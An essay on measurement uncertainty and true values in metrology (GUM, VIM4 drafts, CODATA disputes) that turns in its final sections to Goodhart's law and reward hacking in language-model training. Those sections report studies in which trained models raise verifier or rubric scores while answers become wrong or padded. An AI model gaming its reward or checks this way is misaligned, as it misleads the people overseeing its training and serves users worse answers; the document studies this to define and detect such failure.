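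We can't tell from these figures how many of the conflicts come from unrecognised effects, because some come from plain mistakes and some laboratories may have received slightly different samples. The figures also don't include errors that both members of a pair share, so the results could be further from the truth than they are from one another. Shared errors are a particular concern where experimenters know what others have found. Bailey notes that expectations may influence nuclear and particle physicists, whereas laboratories in a comparison don't know one another's results. The physicists' results agree better, which could mean that physicists estimate their uncertainties better or that they stop looking for errors once they get the expected answer.

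The gravitational constant, G, is the best-known case of open disagreement. The force of gravity between laboratory objects is tiny, and nothing can shield them from the gravity of other nearby objects. In units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², a BIPM group reported 6.67554 in 2014 with a standard uncertainty of 0.00016. Four years later, a group in Wuhan used two different methods and reported 6.674184 and 6.674484, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.000078. The two Wuhan values differ by 2.7 times the standard uncertainty of their difference, so they fail the compatibility test at k = 2. The BIPM value differs from each of them by more than 5 times the corresponding uncertainty.

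CODATA, the international committee that publishes recommended values of the constants, dealt with the conflict among the G measurements by multiplying all their uncertainties by the same factor, 14 for the 2010 values and 3.9 for the 2018 values. The recommended value for 2018, 6.67430, has an uncertainty of 0.00015, which would have been about 0.00004 without the factor. The enlarged uncertainties make the results compatible, but they don't identify who made an error or what it was. The committee also chose the factor to fit the disagreement it could see, so the same method would have given no reason to enlarge the uncertainties of Birge's six results in 1929.

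### Should an uncertainty allow for errors that nobody has thought of?

Grégis describes a 1970 conference at which the astrophysicist Peter Bender argued that recommended values should come with safer uncertainties. When two results conflict, Bender said, either may be wrong, or both may have uncertainties that are too small. He wanted the people compiling the values to give each explanation a probability and average the resulting values, rather than choose one explanation.

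Suppose two results are 10 and 16, each with a standard uncertainty of 1. If we average them as independent results, we get 13 with an uncertainty of 0.7, which is far too small given how much the results differ. If we discard the second, we get 10 with an uncertainty of 1. Following Bender, we might instead give a probability of 40 percent to each result being right and 20 percent to both uncertainties being too small. In that last case, we take the value to be 13 with an uncertainty of 3. The average across all three cases is still 13, but the standard deviation of the combined distribution is 3.1, so the range at k = 2 includes both original results.

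Taylor replied that enlarging the uncertainties was "an admission of defeat". He considered the recommended values the least important product of the work. He argued that compiling them forced physicists to review one another's experiments, and that a precise value that later turned out to be wrong would lead them to an error or even to new physics. With an enlarged uncertainty, they might not notice the error. Taylor compared his values to a sharp cutting tool for people who knew to be careful with it.

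CODATA's experts had a similar argument in November 2014 about the radius of the proton. As de Courtenay and Grégis recount, two kinds of experiment with ordinary hydrogen had agreed on the radius. Experiments in 2010 and 2013 then replaced the electron in hydrogen with a muon, its heavier relative, and got a radius five standard deviations from the older value. One expert argued that the committee should include the new results because its aim was to express the state of knowledge, not to seek true values. The majority thought it made no sense to average results when one of them was "plain wrong". They left out the muon results and kept the discrepancy visible as a puzzle for future research.

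The majority seem right to have rejected averaging. If either the old radius or the new one was correct, a value halfway between them had to be wrong. But leaving out the muon results was risky, and it appears to have turned out badly. The value CODATA recommended for 2018 was about 4 percent smaller than the older one and close to the muon result, so the older experiments seem to have agreed on a wrong value.

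Bender and Taylor were thinking of different users. A physicist testing a theory may prefer a narrow uncertainty because it makes conflicts easy to find, but someone testing drinking water for poison can't wait for future research to correct the result. Grégis, who sympathises with Taylor, accepts this but adds that no one can guarantee a result against unknown errors.

People often allow for unnoticed errors outside the uncertainty statement. In 2011, the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. The stated uncertainty was small enough to make the result look convincing, but many physicists, including some members of the collaboration, didn't believe it because it conflicted with a very successful theory. They thought someone had probably overlooked something, and a year later the collaboration found faults in its equipment. An unnoticed error in a result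 that everyone expects wouldn't raise the same suspicion.

### Does "wrong" just mean "would be revised"?

Someone who wants to do without true values can accept all of this history. They can say that Millikan's value for the electron's charge was wrong in the sense that physicists revised it when they had better methods, and that present results may be wrong in the sense that physicists with better methods would revise them. This interpretation fits how Henrion and Fischhoff counted surprises, since they compared older results with later ones and never with true values.

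If all research on h had stopped in 1929, nobody would have revised Birge's value, but it would still have been wrong. The reply therefore has to be about what better methods would show, whether or not anyone ever uses them. It also needs an account of what makes a method better that doesn't rely on closeness to the truth.

Later methods do not always give better values. In 1929 Birge adopted a speed of light of 299,796 km/s, about 4 km/s higher than the present value. Measurements between 1935 and 1941 then converged on a value 17 km/s lower than the present one. Physicists call this kind of convergence a bandwagon effect. The later value was worse by the present standard, though a physicist in 1941 would have said that the newer measurements had corrected an error.

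A smaller stated uncertainty isn't a good criterion either, because a laboratory could then count its method as improved just by leaving entries out of its uncertainty table. Agreement with other methods is more promising, but Birge's six methods for h agreed with one another and still gave a wrong value.

A more plausible answer is that a method is better if fewer influences disturb it. By this criterion, the measurements at LEP improved when physicists allowed for the current from the trains. But we call that current a disturbance because it affects the measurement of the Z boson's mass without changing the mass itself. We can say this without knowing the mass, but it does seem to assume that there is one. A defender could instead define a disturbance as anything that makes two measurements of the same quantity differ. That definition wouldn't tell us which measurement was disturbed, and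 it would miss any influence that affected every measurement equally.

De Courtenay and Grégis define accuracy without ranking one method above another. They propose that a result is accurate if it would stay the same, within its uncertainty, when people varied the conditions of measurement in every possible way. They relate this to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's view of truth as what inquiry would arrive at if people pursued it to the end. By this definition, Millikan's result was inaccurate even in 1917, before anyone had used X-rays to check it, because the X-ray method was possible.

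This also partly answers the worry that every available method might share a fault. The results are inaccurate as long as some possible method is free of the fault, even if nobody ever thinks of that method. But suppose an ancient baker weighed a loaf with the only set of weights in town and recorded 400 g (in modern units). The weights were too heavy, and the loaf's real mass was 412 g. Someone then ate the loaf, and the weights are lost. No method that anyone can use now or in the future would revise the baker's figure.

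The defender can say that someone with better weights could have corrected the figure at the time. That is true, but it doesn't explain why those weights would have given 412 g. The realist can easily answer that the loaf had a mass of 412 g. A defender who rejects this answer has to accept as a basic, unexplained fact that a measurement nobody made would have given that result. This position is consistent, but it loses the advantage of referring only to things that laboratories can observe.

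The defender has a better case when the supposed error could not have changed any measurement, even in principle. Suppose someone claims that every length in the universe, including every ruler and the distance light travels in a second, has always been twice what we think. It is hard to say what we would be wrong about. The realist argument seems convincing for errors like Millikan's, which have a cause that someone could have found, but it gives us little reason to believe in errors that make no difference to anything.

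### How much a true value has to be

De Courtenay and Grégis defend the true value as what Immanuel Kant called a "regulative idea", one that guides an inquiry without describing an object we could know. When two laboratories correct their results for temperature and calibration, both are trying to find the same value. This common aim makes it sensible to compare the results and to look for an error when they differ. On this view, accuracy depends on how well a community of laboratories finds and corrects errors over time, which depends on whether its institutions fund new and different methods. This is good advice for organising research, but a customer with a single certificate will still want to know whether that result is right.

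Eran Tal puts less weight on truth. According to Grégis, Tal distinguishes at least five meanings of measurement accuracy, and calls closeness to the truth "metaphysical accuracy". Tal argues that metrology would be "mired in scepticism" if metrologists had to judge their instruments against truths they can't know. He describes measurement uncertainty as the uncertainty of predictions a laboratory makes with a model of its instrument. Laboratories can check, as they do with atomic clocks, whether predictions based on different models agree.

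This is a convincing description of the evidence metrologists use. Tal also allows that such agreement can be a powerful test of closeness to the truth. But Birge's results for h agreed across six methods and were still wrong. We can say that a result passed a powerful test and was still inaccurate only if we distinguish the test from what it tests for. Tal's account therefore seems compatible with the realist argument if we take it to explain how people judge accuracy. It conflicts with the argument only if we take it to say that accuracy is nothing more than agreement.

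Mari and Giordani, in *Modeling measurement*, try to reconcile the two sides by making truth relative to a model. Suppose we find the area of a sheet of paper by treating it as a rectangle, measuring sides of 210 mm and 297 mm, and multiplying them to get 62,370 mm². If the lengths are exact, this is the true area of the rectangle in our model. But the real sheet isn't a perfect rectangle, and if its corners are one degree away from square, its area is about 10 mm² smaller. Mari and Giordani say that a statement can be true of a model, while a model can only be more or less similar to the world. Uncertainty covers, among other things, how good that similarity is.

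In an earlier paper, *On the relations between error and uncertainty in measurement*, Mari (2012) applies a related idea to calibration. He calls the values of reference standards "operatively true" because people assign them by design when they construct a measuring scale, though he acknowledges that standards in everyday use typically have some uncertainty.

These proposals show that a laboratory can use "true" and "error" without claiming to know the world exactly. They deal less well with errors that nobody has noticed. Millikan's value for the electron's charge was correct for a model in which air was slightly less viscous than it really is. He hadn't recognised this difference between the model and the world, so his stated uncertainty couldn't cover it. To say that the model was less like the world than he thought, we again have to compare it with something other than models and results.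 Mari and Giordani seem to accept this, since they add that in measurement the concept of a true value also applies to actual quantities.

The philosopher Paul Teller goes furthest in the other direction. De Courtenay and Grégis report that he gives up what he calls "measurement accuracy realism" because of considerations much like definitional uncertainty. His argument is a serious problem for anyone who defines accuracy as distance from a unique value.

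But everyone can be wrong even if there is no unique true value, as long as some values are false. For example, 530 µm is false for the uneven sheet, so if a shared fault led every laboratory to report that thickness, they would all be wrong. Teller's argument is also weaker for constants such as the electron's charge, which have a single true value even in VIM3, so we can't excuse Millikan's result by saying the definition was incomplete.

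## Is uncertainty doubt about a value or a spread of values?

If every laboratory could be wrong about a quantity at once, each has some reason to doubt its own result. Metrologists disagree about whether "uncertainty" should mean this doubt. The GUM and VIM3 define uncertainty as a parameter, usually a standard deviation, that describes the spread of the values attributed to the measurand. GUM-1, an introduction to the GUM that the JCGM published in 2023, describes it as "the doubt about the true value of the measurand" that remains after measuring.

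The second definition is older than GUM-1. Possolo (2025), in *Measurement uncertainty redefined*, traces it to a guide he wrote for NIST in 2015. That guide drew on a similar description that Stephanie Bell of Britain's National Physical Laboratory published in 1999. Possolo says the main motive for the redefinition was Thompson's 2011 critical review of the existing definition.

Both sides can appeal to the GUM. Mari and colleagues point out that the GUM explains "uncertainty" as doubt about the validity of a result, and adds that people also use the word for the quantities that measure this doubt. The GUM then bases its formal definition on the second use. Suppose a laboratory reports that a uniform sheet is 500.0 µm thick with a standard uncertainty of 1.35 µm. The uncertainty is the 1.35 µm under the GUM's formal definition, but under the definition in GUM-1 it is the laboratory's doubt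 about the thickness, and 1.35 µm is one way to express that doubt.

### What is the distribution about?

Bich, who leads the working group responsible for the GUM, argued for the newer definition in a webinar in July 2025. One of his reasons is that the current definition is hard to distinguish from that of standard uncertainty, which the VIM defines as uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. The current definition already makes uncertainty a parameter such as a standard deviation, so it isn't clear what expressing it as a standard deviation would add.

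Bich also wants a definition that covers more kinds of measurement. The position of a hole in a metal plate has two coordinates, and a laboratory that measures both needs a covariance matrix to show how its doubts about them are related. If a laboratory is 95 percent sure that a blood sample belongs to group A, it can't report a standard deviation, because blood groups aren't numbers.

A single parameter can mislead even when the measurand is a single number. Suppose a technician can't remember whether she has already subtracted a correction of 6 µm, so the sheet is either 500 µm or 506 µm thick, with equal probability. Leaving aside other sources of uncertainty, the standard deviation is 3 µm around an average of 503 µm, which is a thickness the sheet certainly doesn't have. Possolo and Bodnar, in *Redefining Standard Measurement Uncertainty*, make the related point that the probability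 of a range of one standard uncertainty either side depends on the distribution. It is about 68 percent for a normal distribution but only 58 percent for a rectangular one. (They print 55.7 percent for the rectangular case, apparently a slip for 57.7.)

The most fundamental argument for the newer definition is about what a probability distribution describes. Bich doesn't set it out step by step in the slides, but stresses that the doubt is about the measurand, given its estimate, not about the estimate.

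If its distribution is roughly normal, the laboratory that reports 500.0 µm gives a probability of about 68 percent to the range from 498.65 µm to 501.35 µm. The obvious interpretation is that this is the probability that the sheet's thickness lies in that range. It can't be the probability that the reported value lies there, because the laboratory already knows that it does. This interpretation also explains why some values are more reasonable to attribute to the sheet than others. Attributing 480 µm would be unreasonable because the sheet is almost certainly not 480 µm thick.

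The argument depends on how we understand probability, as Bich acknowledges. Someone who treats probabilities as frequencies will say that the thickness is fixed and only the estimates vary between repetitions. But the GUM accepts degrees of belief and assigns distributions to offsets that never vary, so its defenders can't easily use this reply.

Defenders could say instead that the 1.35 µm predicts how far other laboratories' results will be from 500.0 µm. But those results have their own uncertainty, so the figure is correct only for a comparison with a laboratory whose uncertainty is negligible. Such a laboratory may not exist, and appealing to one comes close to using a true value under another name.

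### Is doubt too psychological?

Mari and colleagues object that doubt is psychological, whereas the GUM defined uncertainty as a mathematical entity. They wonder whether any metrologist would want to write an uncertainty budget, the table of uncertainty components, as a list of doubts for a psychologist to analyse.

Bich agrees that uncertainty in the new sense is a subjective state of mind. But he says laboratories would keep expressing it with the same standard deviations, intervals and covariance matrices, so their practice would not change. Mari and colleagues also accept that evaluating uncertainty involves subjective judgment, since the GUM bases Type B evaluations on degrees of belief. They object that GUM-1 confuses how people evaluate uncertainty with what uncertainty is.

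The complaint is stronger when people's doubts don't match their evidence. Suppose a technician has never checked the zero setting of her micrometer or considered that it could be wrong. She has no doubt about it, so if uncertainty is her doubt, the zero setting contributes nothing to the uncertainty. The GUM's definition avoids this because it refers to values that could *reasonably* be attributed to the measurand, and her failure to think about the zero doesn't make other values unreasonable. The newer definition is surely intended to mean the doubt that the evidence justifies, but it would be better if it included the word "reasonable".

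The word "doubt" causes other difficulties. Bich cites a 1961 dictionary for learners of English that explains doubt as uncertainty of mind and uncertainty as doubt. This supports his claim that the two words mean much the same, but it also suggests that defining uncertainty as doubt won't much help someone who doesn't understand "uncertainty". Possolo discusses a worry that such words make measurement look bad, particularly in laboratory medicine. A patient may be alarmed to read that the hospital has doubts about her blood test, even if the result is more than good enough for her treatment.

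Mari and colleagues agree that defining uncertainty as a parameter is too narrow, partly because some measurands have several components. They would call it a "mathematical entity" that characterises the dispersion of reasonable values, with a parameter as a special case. This definition would cover the hole in the plate and the forgotten correction, since a covariance matrix and a distribution with two peaks are both mathematical entities. The need for a more general definition is a good reason to change the old one, but it doesn't show that uncertainty has to be doubt.

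### Does the true value come back?

The same critics object that GUM-1 replaces doubt about the measured value, which the laboratory produced, with doubt about a true value that the laboratory generally doesn't know. They say this is a major change and that GUM-1 doesn't justify it.

By 2025, the proposed definition no longer contained the word "true". JCGM's background note for the webinar gives it as "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement", and explains that "true" is redundant. But if the word is redundant, leaving it out doesn't change the definition, so this shouldn't satisfy anyone who objects to the concept of a true value. The GUM used the same redundancy argument as a reason to stop talking about true values, whereas the 2025 proposal used it to support a definition that is openly about the unknown value.

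Bich doesn't hide this. He describes the true value as a key element of estimation theory, which he calls the cornerstone of data treatment, and says that in several cases it exists and can be known exactly. (The speed of light in metres per second is presumably one.)

Mari and colleagues reply that the parameters of probabilistic models do have true values, and that this is unproblematic. But laboratories measure empirical properties of objects, not parameters of models. If we program a computer to produce random readings around 500 µm, then 500 µm is the true value of a parameter because we put it into the program. Estimation theory can tell us how to recover that value from the readings, but nobody put a number into the sheet. Similarly, if we fit a straight line to the price of bread over ten years, the line has a definite slope, but that doesn't show that the price rose at a steady rate.

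This reply seems right that the usefulness of estimation theory doesn't prove that every measured object has a true value. But the customer wants to put the sheet itself into a slot. If the distribution is only about a model's parameter, the customer needs some reason to think that the parameter describes the sheet. The natural reason, when the sheet is uniform, is that it has a thickness, which the parameter represents, but if the sheet is uneven, the parameter may not represent any one thing. So the distinction gives us a reason to check whether the model fits in each case, but not a reason to deny that the laboratory is in doubt about the thickness when the model does fit.

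Mari and colleagues want a definition that people can use whether or not they think true values exist. They don't themselves deny that true values exist. They list several things that the "validity" of a measured value could mean: that the value is a true value of the measurand, that it properly conveys the information the measurement provided, or that nobody made a mistake in obtaining and recording it. They consider this flexibility a great strength while the field is in transition.

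The drawback is that people can accept the same definition and still disagree about whether a result is valid. If an unnoticed effect leads a careful laboratory to report 500.0 µm for a sheet that is 504 µm thick, the measured value is invalid in the first sense and valid in the other two.

### Measurands without a single value

The newer definition refers to "the" value of the measurand, which assumes there is only one. Mari and colleagues object that this excludes most everyday measurands, whose definitions allow several values. A person's height, for example, varies by about a centimetre over the day, and people who ask about it don't specify a time.

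Kacker's earlier complaint that coverage intervals don't apply to ordinary measurands has the same basis. The JCGM's supplements to the GUM define a coverage interval as one that contains the true value with a stated probability, but an ordinary measurand has a range of true values. *True value and uncertainty in measurement* (Kacker, 2018) adds that the GUM's own concept of uncertainty still applies, because it concerns only the values people assign to the measurand.

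JCGM's definition of a coverage interval in VIM3, as one that contains the *set* of true values, seems to avoid this problem but doesn't fit how laboratories calculate such intervals. For the uneven sheet, where the customer hasn't said which place to measure, the laboratory gets 500 µm with a standard uncertainty of 5.2 µm, so its interval at k = 2 runs from 489.6 µm to 510.4 µm. If the sheet is 515 µm thick at one edge, the interval doesn't contain the whole set of true values. The calculation gives a probability for one number, such as the thickness at a randomly chosen place, not for a set. To cover the whole set, the laboratory would have to look for the thinnest and thickest places. Kacker's complaint therefore still applies to the wording in VIM3.

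Bich can reply with a passage from the GUM's statement of its own scope, which he quotes in his slides. If a phenomenon can be represented only as a distribution of values, the measurands are the quantities that describe the distribution. For the uneven sheet, the laboratory could treat the average thickness and the standard deviation of the thickness from place to place as two separate measurands. Suppose it takes one reading at each of 25 random places and gets an average of 503 µm. It could then report:

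| Measurand | Measured value | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Average thickness | 503 µm | 1.6 µm |
| Standard deviation of the thickness across the sheet | 5.0 µm | about 0.9 µm |

Each of these has a single value for practical purposes, so it makes sense to speak of doubt about that value. The 5.0 µm is now a finding about the sheet and no longer part of the uncertainty. This seems more helpful than reporting a single thickness with an uncertainty of 5.2 µm, because the customer can see that the sheet is uneven.

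However, the laboratory has answered two questions that the customer didn't ask. Sometimes the customer will welcome this, but a nurse who records a patient's height as 172 cm has no use for the average and standard deviation of the height over the day. This is the kind of redefinition that Mari and colleagues want to avoid. The simplest repair to the newer definition would be to refer to doubt about *a* true value. This would allow for several true values but make it less clear what the distribution is about.

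### The drafts of the fourth edition

The VIM working group had tried this repair before the webinar. Its 2021 first draft of the fourth edition (VIM4) still defined uncertainty as a parameter, with a note that readers could interpret uncertainty as doubt, either about the essentially unique true value or about which measured value to choose.

JCGM's *Template for comments and convener's observations* (2023) contains the reactions to this note. French metrologists complained that the two readings reflected a difference between the JCGM's two working groups and would confuse people. The Belarusian metrology institute wanted to keep only the reading about the measured value. The laboratory accreditation organisation ILAC wanted the true value removed, arguing that nobody considers such a value for physical parameters, except probably the constants that define the units. Another commenter asked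 whether "unique" was needed, since a true value might always be unique.

The working group removed "unique" but kept the true value. It rejected the Belarusian proposal and replied that uncertainty concerns doubt about a true value. In the second draft, from July 2023, JCGM again defines uncertainty as a parameter for dispersion, but the note now mentions only doubt about a true value. This makes it harder for Mari and colleagues, who belong to the same working group, to present the connection with true values as a break with the accepted view. However, the note's wording, "a" true value, allows for measurands that have several.

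The second draft already treated true values as a special case of reference values, as the 2026 draft does. But it also changed the definition of the coverage interval in the direction that Kacker opposes. The interval now contains the value of the measurand, in the singular, instead of the set of true values, as in VIM3. A note adds that some people consider this value a true value. The second draft therefore keeps the older definition of uncertainty, which applies to measurands with several values, alongside a coverage interval that seems to require just one.

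### The webinar and the vote

Official accounts differ on what happened next. According to the JCGM's background note, the two working groups had agreed on the new definition before the webinar on 2 July 2025. According to the minutes in JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), they had agreed on ten related entries but not on the definition of uncertainty itself, because the vocabulary group worried that people might not accept such a radical change. The minutes are probably more reliable, since they are later and the leaders of both groups attended the meeting. They also correct the background note's count of comments on the second draft from over 1,500 to over 750.

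The attendance figures also differ. BIPM's *Webinar explores future definition of 'measurement uncertainty'* (2025) gives more than 2,000 participants across Zoom, YouTube and LinkedIn, whereas the minutes give about 900. The larger figure may include people who watched on other platforms, but the minutes are again the better source.

About 450 people answered two questions during the webinar. Two thirds were in favour of including the new definition in VIM4, and half said they needed more justification to form an opinion. If everyone answered both questions, about 300 were in favour and about 225 wanted more justification, so at least 75 people gave both answers. The minutes suggest that some people may have been confused by the questions. The JCGM's chair had said at the start that this was not a formal vote, and it seems best to treat the result as a sign of interest in the new definition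 rather than a mandate for it.

A significant number of the vocabulary group's members thought the webinar had not presented all sides evenly. Some of them then wrote the paper by Mari and colleagues, published in December 2025.

The BIPM had announced that the next draft of VIM4 would include the new definition, but it didn't. The JCGM's leaders had concluded that metrologists needed more information before a decision, and providing it was taking a long time. The vocabulary group therefore kept the older definition in the third draft as a default, so that work on VIM4 could continue. The draft doesn't show that the group's members had settled the dispute. Ehrlich told the January 2026 meeting that they had expected objections if they included the new definition, and might now get objections for leaving it out.

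At that meeting, the JCGM decided to give its eight member organisations six months to vote on publishing the draft. It would consider editorial corrections before publication but leave substantive technical comments for a future edition. The outcome of the vote is unconfirmed. If the organisations approve the draft without changing either text, the JCGM's vocabulary will describe uncertainty as a spread of attributed values, while its introduction to the GUM will describe it as doubt about a true value.

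## Defining Goodhart failure against a reference evaluator

Definitions of Goodhart failure usually assume a true objective, much as Gauss assumed a true value. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between an intended goal and its proxy collapse. The goal is a function G(s) that assigns a number to every possible state s of the world, and the proxy is a function M(s). A regulator doesn't know enough to act on G, so it acts on M, for instance by allowing only states in which M is above some threshold.

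In their simplest case, the proxy M is the goal G plus normally distributed noise. This is Gauss's model, with the goal as the true value and the noise as the error. In their other cases, the relationship between M and G changes in extreme states, the regulator's action breaks the causal link between M and G, or another agent with different goals exploits the proxy. For example, a teacher who alters her pupils' marks changes M without changing G, which is what they have learned. We can't describe any of these cases in their terms without mentioning G.

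This causes no difficulty when a goal is definite. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) examines language models trained with a verifier, an automatic checker that accepts or rejects their answers. It counts a rise in accepted answers together with a fall in correct answers as reward hacking, the usual term for Goodhart failure in machine learning. It also tracks the hacked share, the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong. For example, if acceptance rises from 50 to 80 percent while correctness falls from 45 to 30 percent, and the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the hacked share rises from 10 to 62.5 percent.

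*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on general-purpose AI, makes the same assumption about much vaguer goals. It treats the objective a system learns from as at best a proxy for a "true objective". But if the goal is to give good advice or to educate children well, it isn't clear that there is a function that gives each state exactly one number. A committee whose members want incompatible things may have no G.

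### Comparing the proxy with a second measure

Some definitions need only two measures, whether or not either is true. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, consider a set of policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and two reward functions, which score what a policy does. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average total rewards that policy π earns under each. The two reward functions are hackable relative to the set if it contains policies π and π′ for which

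J₁(π) < J₁(π′)  and  J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the robot gets a reward only for the attic, its reward function ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, while the owner ranks them the other way. If it gets equal rewards for the attic and the bedroom, its reward function and the owner never rank two policies in opposite orders, though the robot gets no reward for cleaning the kitchen.

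Swapping the two reward functions makes no difference to the definition. Skalse and colleagues call this symmetry counter-intuitive, because they started with a proxy and a true reward. A metrologist would find it familiar, because the test of metrological compatibility is also symmetric. When two results fail that test, we still have to find out which one is wrong.

The definition is very strict, however, because a single reversal of any size is enough. If we allow every policy, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives all policies the same score. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition canonical but particularly strict, and applies it to a set of two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is best by one of the reward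 functions. The question is then whether switching from one policy to the other raises the score on one reward function and lowers it on the other.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such changes in language models. Human judgments are expensive, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model, a model with six billion parameters that scores answers, and defined its scores as the ground truth. Smaller reward models learned from its preferences and served as proxies. One method of optimisation was to generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy scored highest. As n increased, the gold score followed the curve

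R = d(α − βd)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from its starting point, and α and β are fitted constants. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score rises to a peak of 2.5 at d = 5 and returns to its starting value at d = 10, while the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between the two scores as a sign of how much the optimisation has exploited the proxy.

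The gold model's scores are in effect reference values, because they are known and the experimenters have agreed to compare other scores with them. Nobody has to believe that the model has perfect judgment, and people might disagree with its scores. Within the experiment, the scores are correct by definition, just as the mass of the cylinder near Paris was exactly one kilogram.

A successor to this work uses a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

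√min(log M, K)

where M is now the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is a limit on how far the model may move from its starting point. If K isn't the constraint, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the gain by about 41 percent. In their theory, the gold reward encodes human preferences and nobody ever observes it. In their experiments, it is the output of a model that anyone can run. So "gold" covers both an unknown true value and a known conventional one, like "reference value" in VIM3. Aouad and colleagues still define overoptimisation as the situation in which increasing the proxy reward decreases the *true* reward.

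Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) are more careful about their reference in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a language model to answer medical and science questions, using a verifier that checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. Three stronger models from different companies then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, and the paper treats this panel as "a stronger reference, not ground truth".

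Their exploitation rate is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. With a weak verifier, it rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With a stronger verifier, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. They call these rates lower bounds because only unanimous rejections count. This follows if unanimous rejections are always right, but they also acknowledge that the evaluators may share failures.

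Whether we find a Goodhart failure can depend on which reference evaluator we use. After training with the stronger verifier, judges who used the medical rubrics preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8 percent of the questions. Without the rubrics, the same three judges preferred the original model's answers for 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was for including things, so padding an answer did little to lower its score. Mahmoud and colleagues call this reward hacking, which assumes that judgments without the rubrics are closer to what we want from a medical answer. That assumption is plausible, but the comparison shows only that the two references disagree.

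### Steiner's case against true values

In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts about AI systems that learn human values, Charlie Steiner argues that there is no unique true objective to compare a proxy with. In the last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, he gives the name "Absolute Goodhart" to the usual picture, in which people have a fixed set of true values and an AI learns a proxy for them. On that picture, optimising even a very close proxy will probably lead to states of the world where the proxy and the true values diverge, so the attempt to learn human values seems doomed.

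Steiner objects that people are physical systems and have no list of values for an AI to find. To infer someone's values, we have to choose a model of that person and their surroundings, and several models may be acceptable. For example, every day a woman buys cigarettes and says she wants to stop. We can model her as someone who values smoking and says what others want to hear, or as someone who values her health and has little self-control. Both models predict her behaviour. Steiner thinks that more than one model can still be acceptable even if we know the exact state of her brain.

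He proposes "Relative Goodhart" instead, which compares inferred values only with other inferred values. The old arguments then show that sets of inferred values can diverge under optimisation. In easy cases, the two views agree. If trainers reward dolphins for each piece of litter they bring, and the dolphins learn to tear litter into smaller pieces, the scheme has failed by every sensible account of what the trainers wanted.

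Steiner says that complete physical information would leave the question open, so his claim is closer to definitional uncertainty than to ordinary ignorance. This differs from saying that the examples show only that values are hard to infer, just as an electron has an exact mass that nobody knows. He may be right about some values and wrong about others. The smoker might settle the matter by thinking for an afternoon, but someone asked how much beauty is worth in units of justice might never settle it.

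Another reply is that arguments about Goodhart's law assume true values because this is the best case for optimising a proxy. If doing so is dangerous even with a definite target, it will hardly be safer without one. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't explain what a failure consists of without a target.

Steiner answers that people have preferences about how others should model them, which he calls meta-preferences. An AI behaves badly if it models people in ways they disapprove of or resolves conflicts between models in a way they wouldn't like. He admits that this is self-referential, because the AI has to infer meta-preferences too, but accepts this. The same mistake could make a system misunderstand both the smoker and how she wants to be understood, and comparing the two inferences wouldn't reveal it.

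### A definition with a reference and a tolerance

Metrology suggests a way to define failure without a true objective. Let P and R be the average scores that the proxy and a reference evaluator give to the same things, on a common scale. With the subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after optimisation, the growth of the gap is

D = (P₁ − R₁) − (P₀ − R₀)

and optimising the proxy fails relative to R if

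D > k · u(D)

where u(D) is the standard uncertainty of D and k is a chosen number, usually 2.

The right-hand side comes from JCGM's test of metrological compatibility. Gao and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues supply the comparison with a stronger evaluator, and Steiner gives a reason not to call that evaluator true. None of them proposes the combined definition, which is an inference from the metrology. It also differs from JCGM's test in two ways. First, it counts a gap only if the proxy has risen more than R, because a larger rise in R would not be a problem. Second, JCGM's test compares two results for the same measurand, whereas a proxy and R may measure different things, so the difference between them is meaningful only if they are on a common scale. Gao and colleagues partly achieved this by shifting every reward model's scores so that the starting model averaged zero.

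Suppose a school uses marks in an arithmetic examination as its proxy, and the reference is a score out of 100 that experienced teachers give to a sample of pupils after interviewing them. Both averages start at 65. After a year of drilling, the examination average is 85 with a standard uncertainty of 2, and the teachers' average is 70 with a standard uncertainty of 3, so the gap has grown by 15. If the errors are independent and we treat the starting scores as exact, the standard uncertainty of this increase is √(2² + 3²), or 3.6, and the limit at k = 2 is 7.2. The increase is well above the limit, so drilling has produced a Goodhart failure relative to the teachers' scores. If the starting scores are as uncertain as the later ones, the limit rises to 10.2, which the increase still exceeds.

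The gap doesn't show that drilling has harmed the pupils. The teachers' average rose by 5, with an uncertainty of about 4.2, so we can't tell whether the pupils improved. If both averages had started at 50, the gap would still be 15, but the teachers' average would have risen by 20 and the pupils would clearly be better at arithmetic. The definition covers only whether a proxy overstates progress, which is a narrower question than the one most parents care about. To show harm, we would also need R to fall by more than the chosen multiple of its own uncertainty. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gap appears before the gold score starts to fall.

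### When the objective has several readings

The teachers also have to decide what "good at arithmetic" means. Suppose the pupils would score 82 if it means calculating quickly and accurately, 58 if it means solving unfamiliar problems, and something in between if it means a mixture of the two. If all these readings are admissible, meaning consistent with what the school said it wanted, R has definitional uncertainty.

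We could treat this like any other component of uncertainty. A rectangular distribution from 58 to 82 has a standard deviation of 12/√3, or 6.9, and the total is

√(2² + 3² + 6.9²) = 7.8

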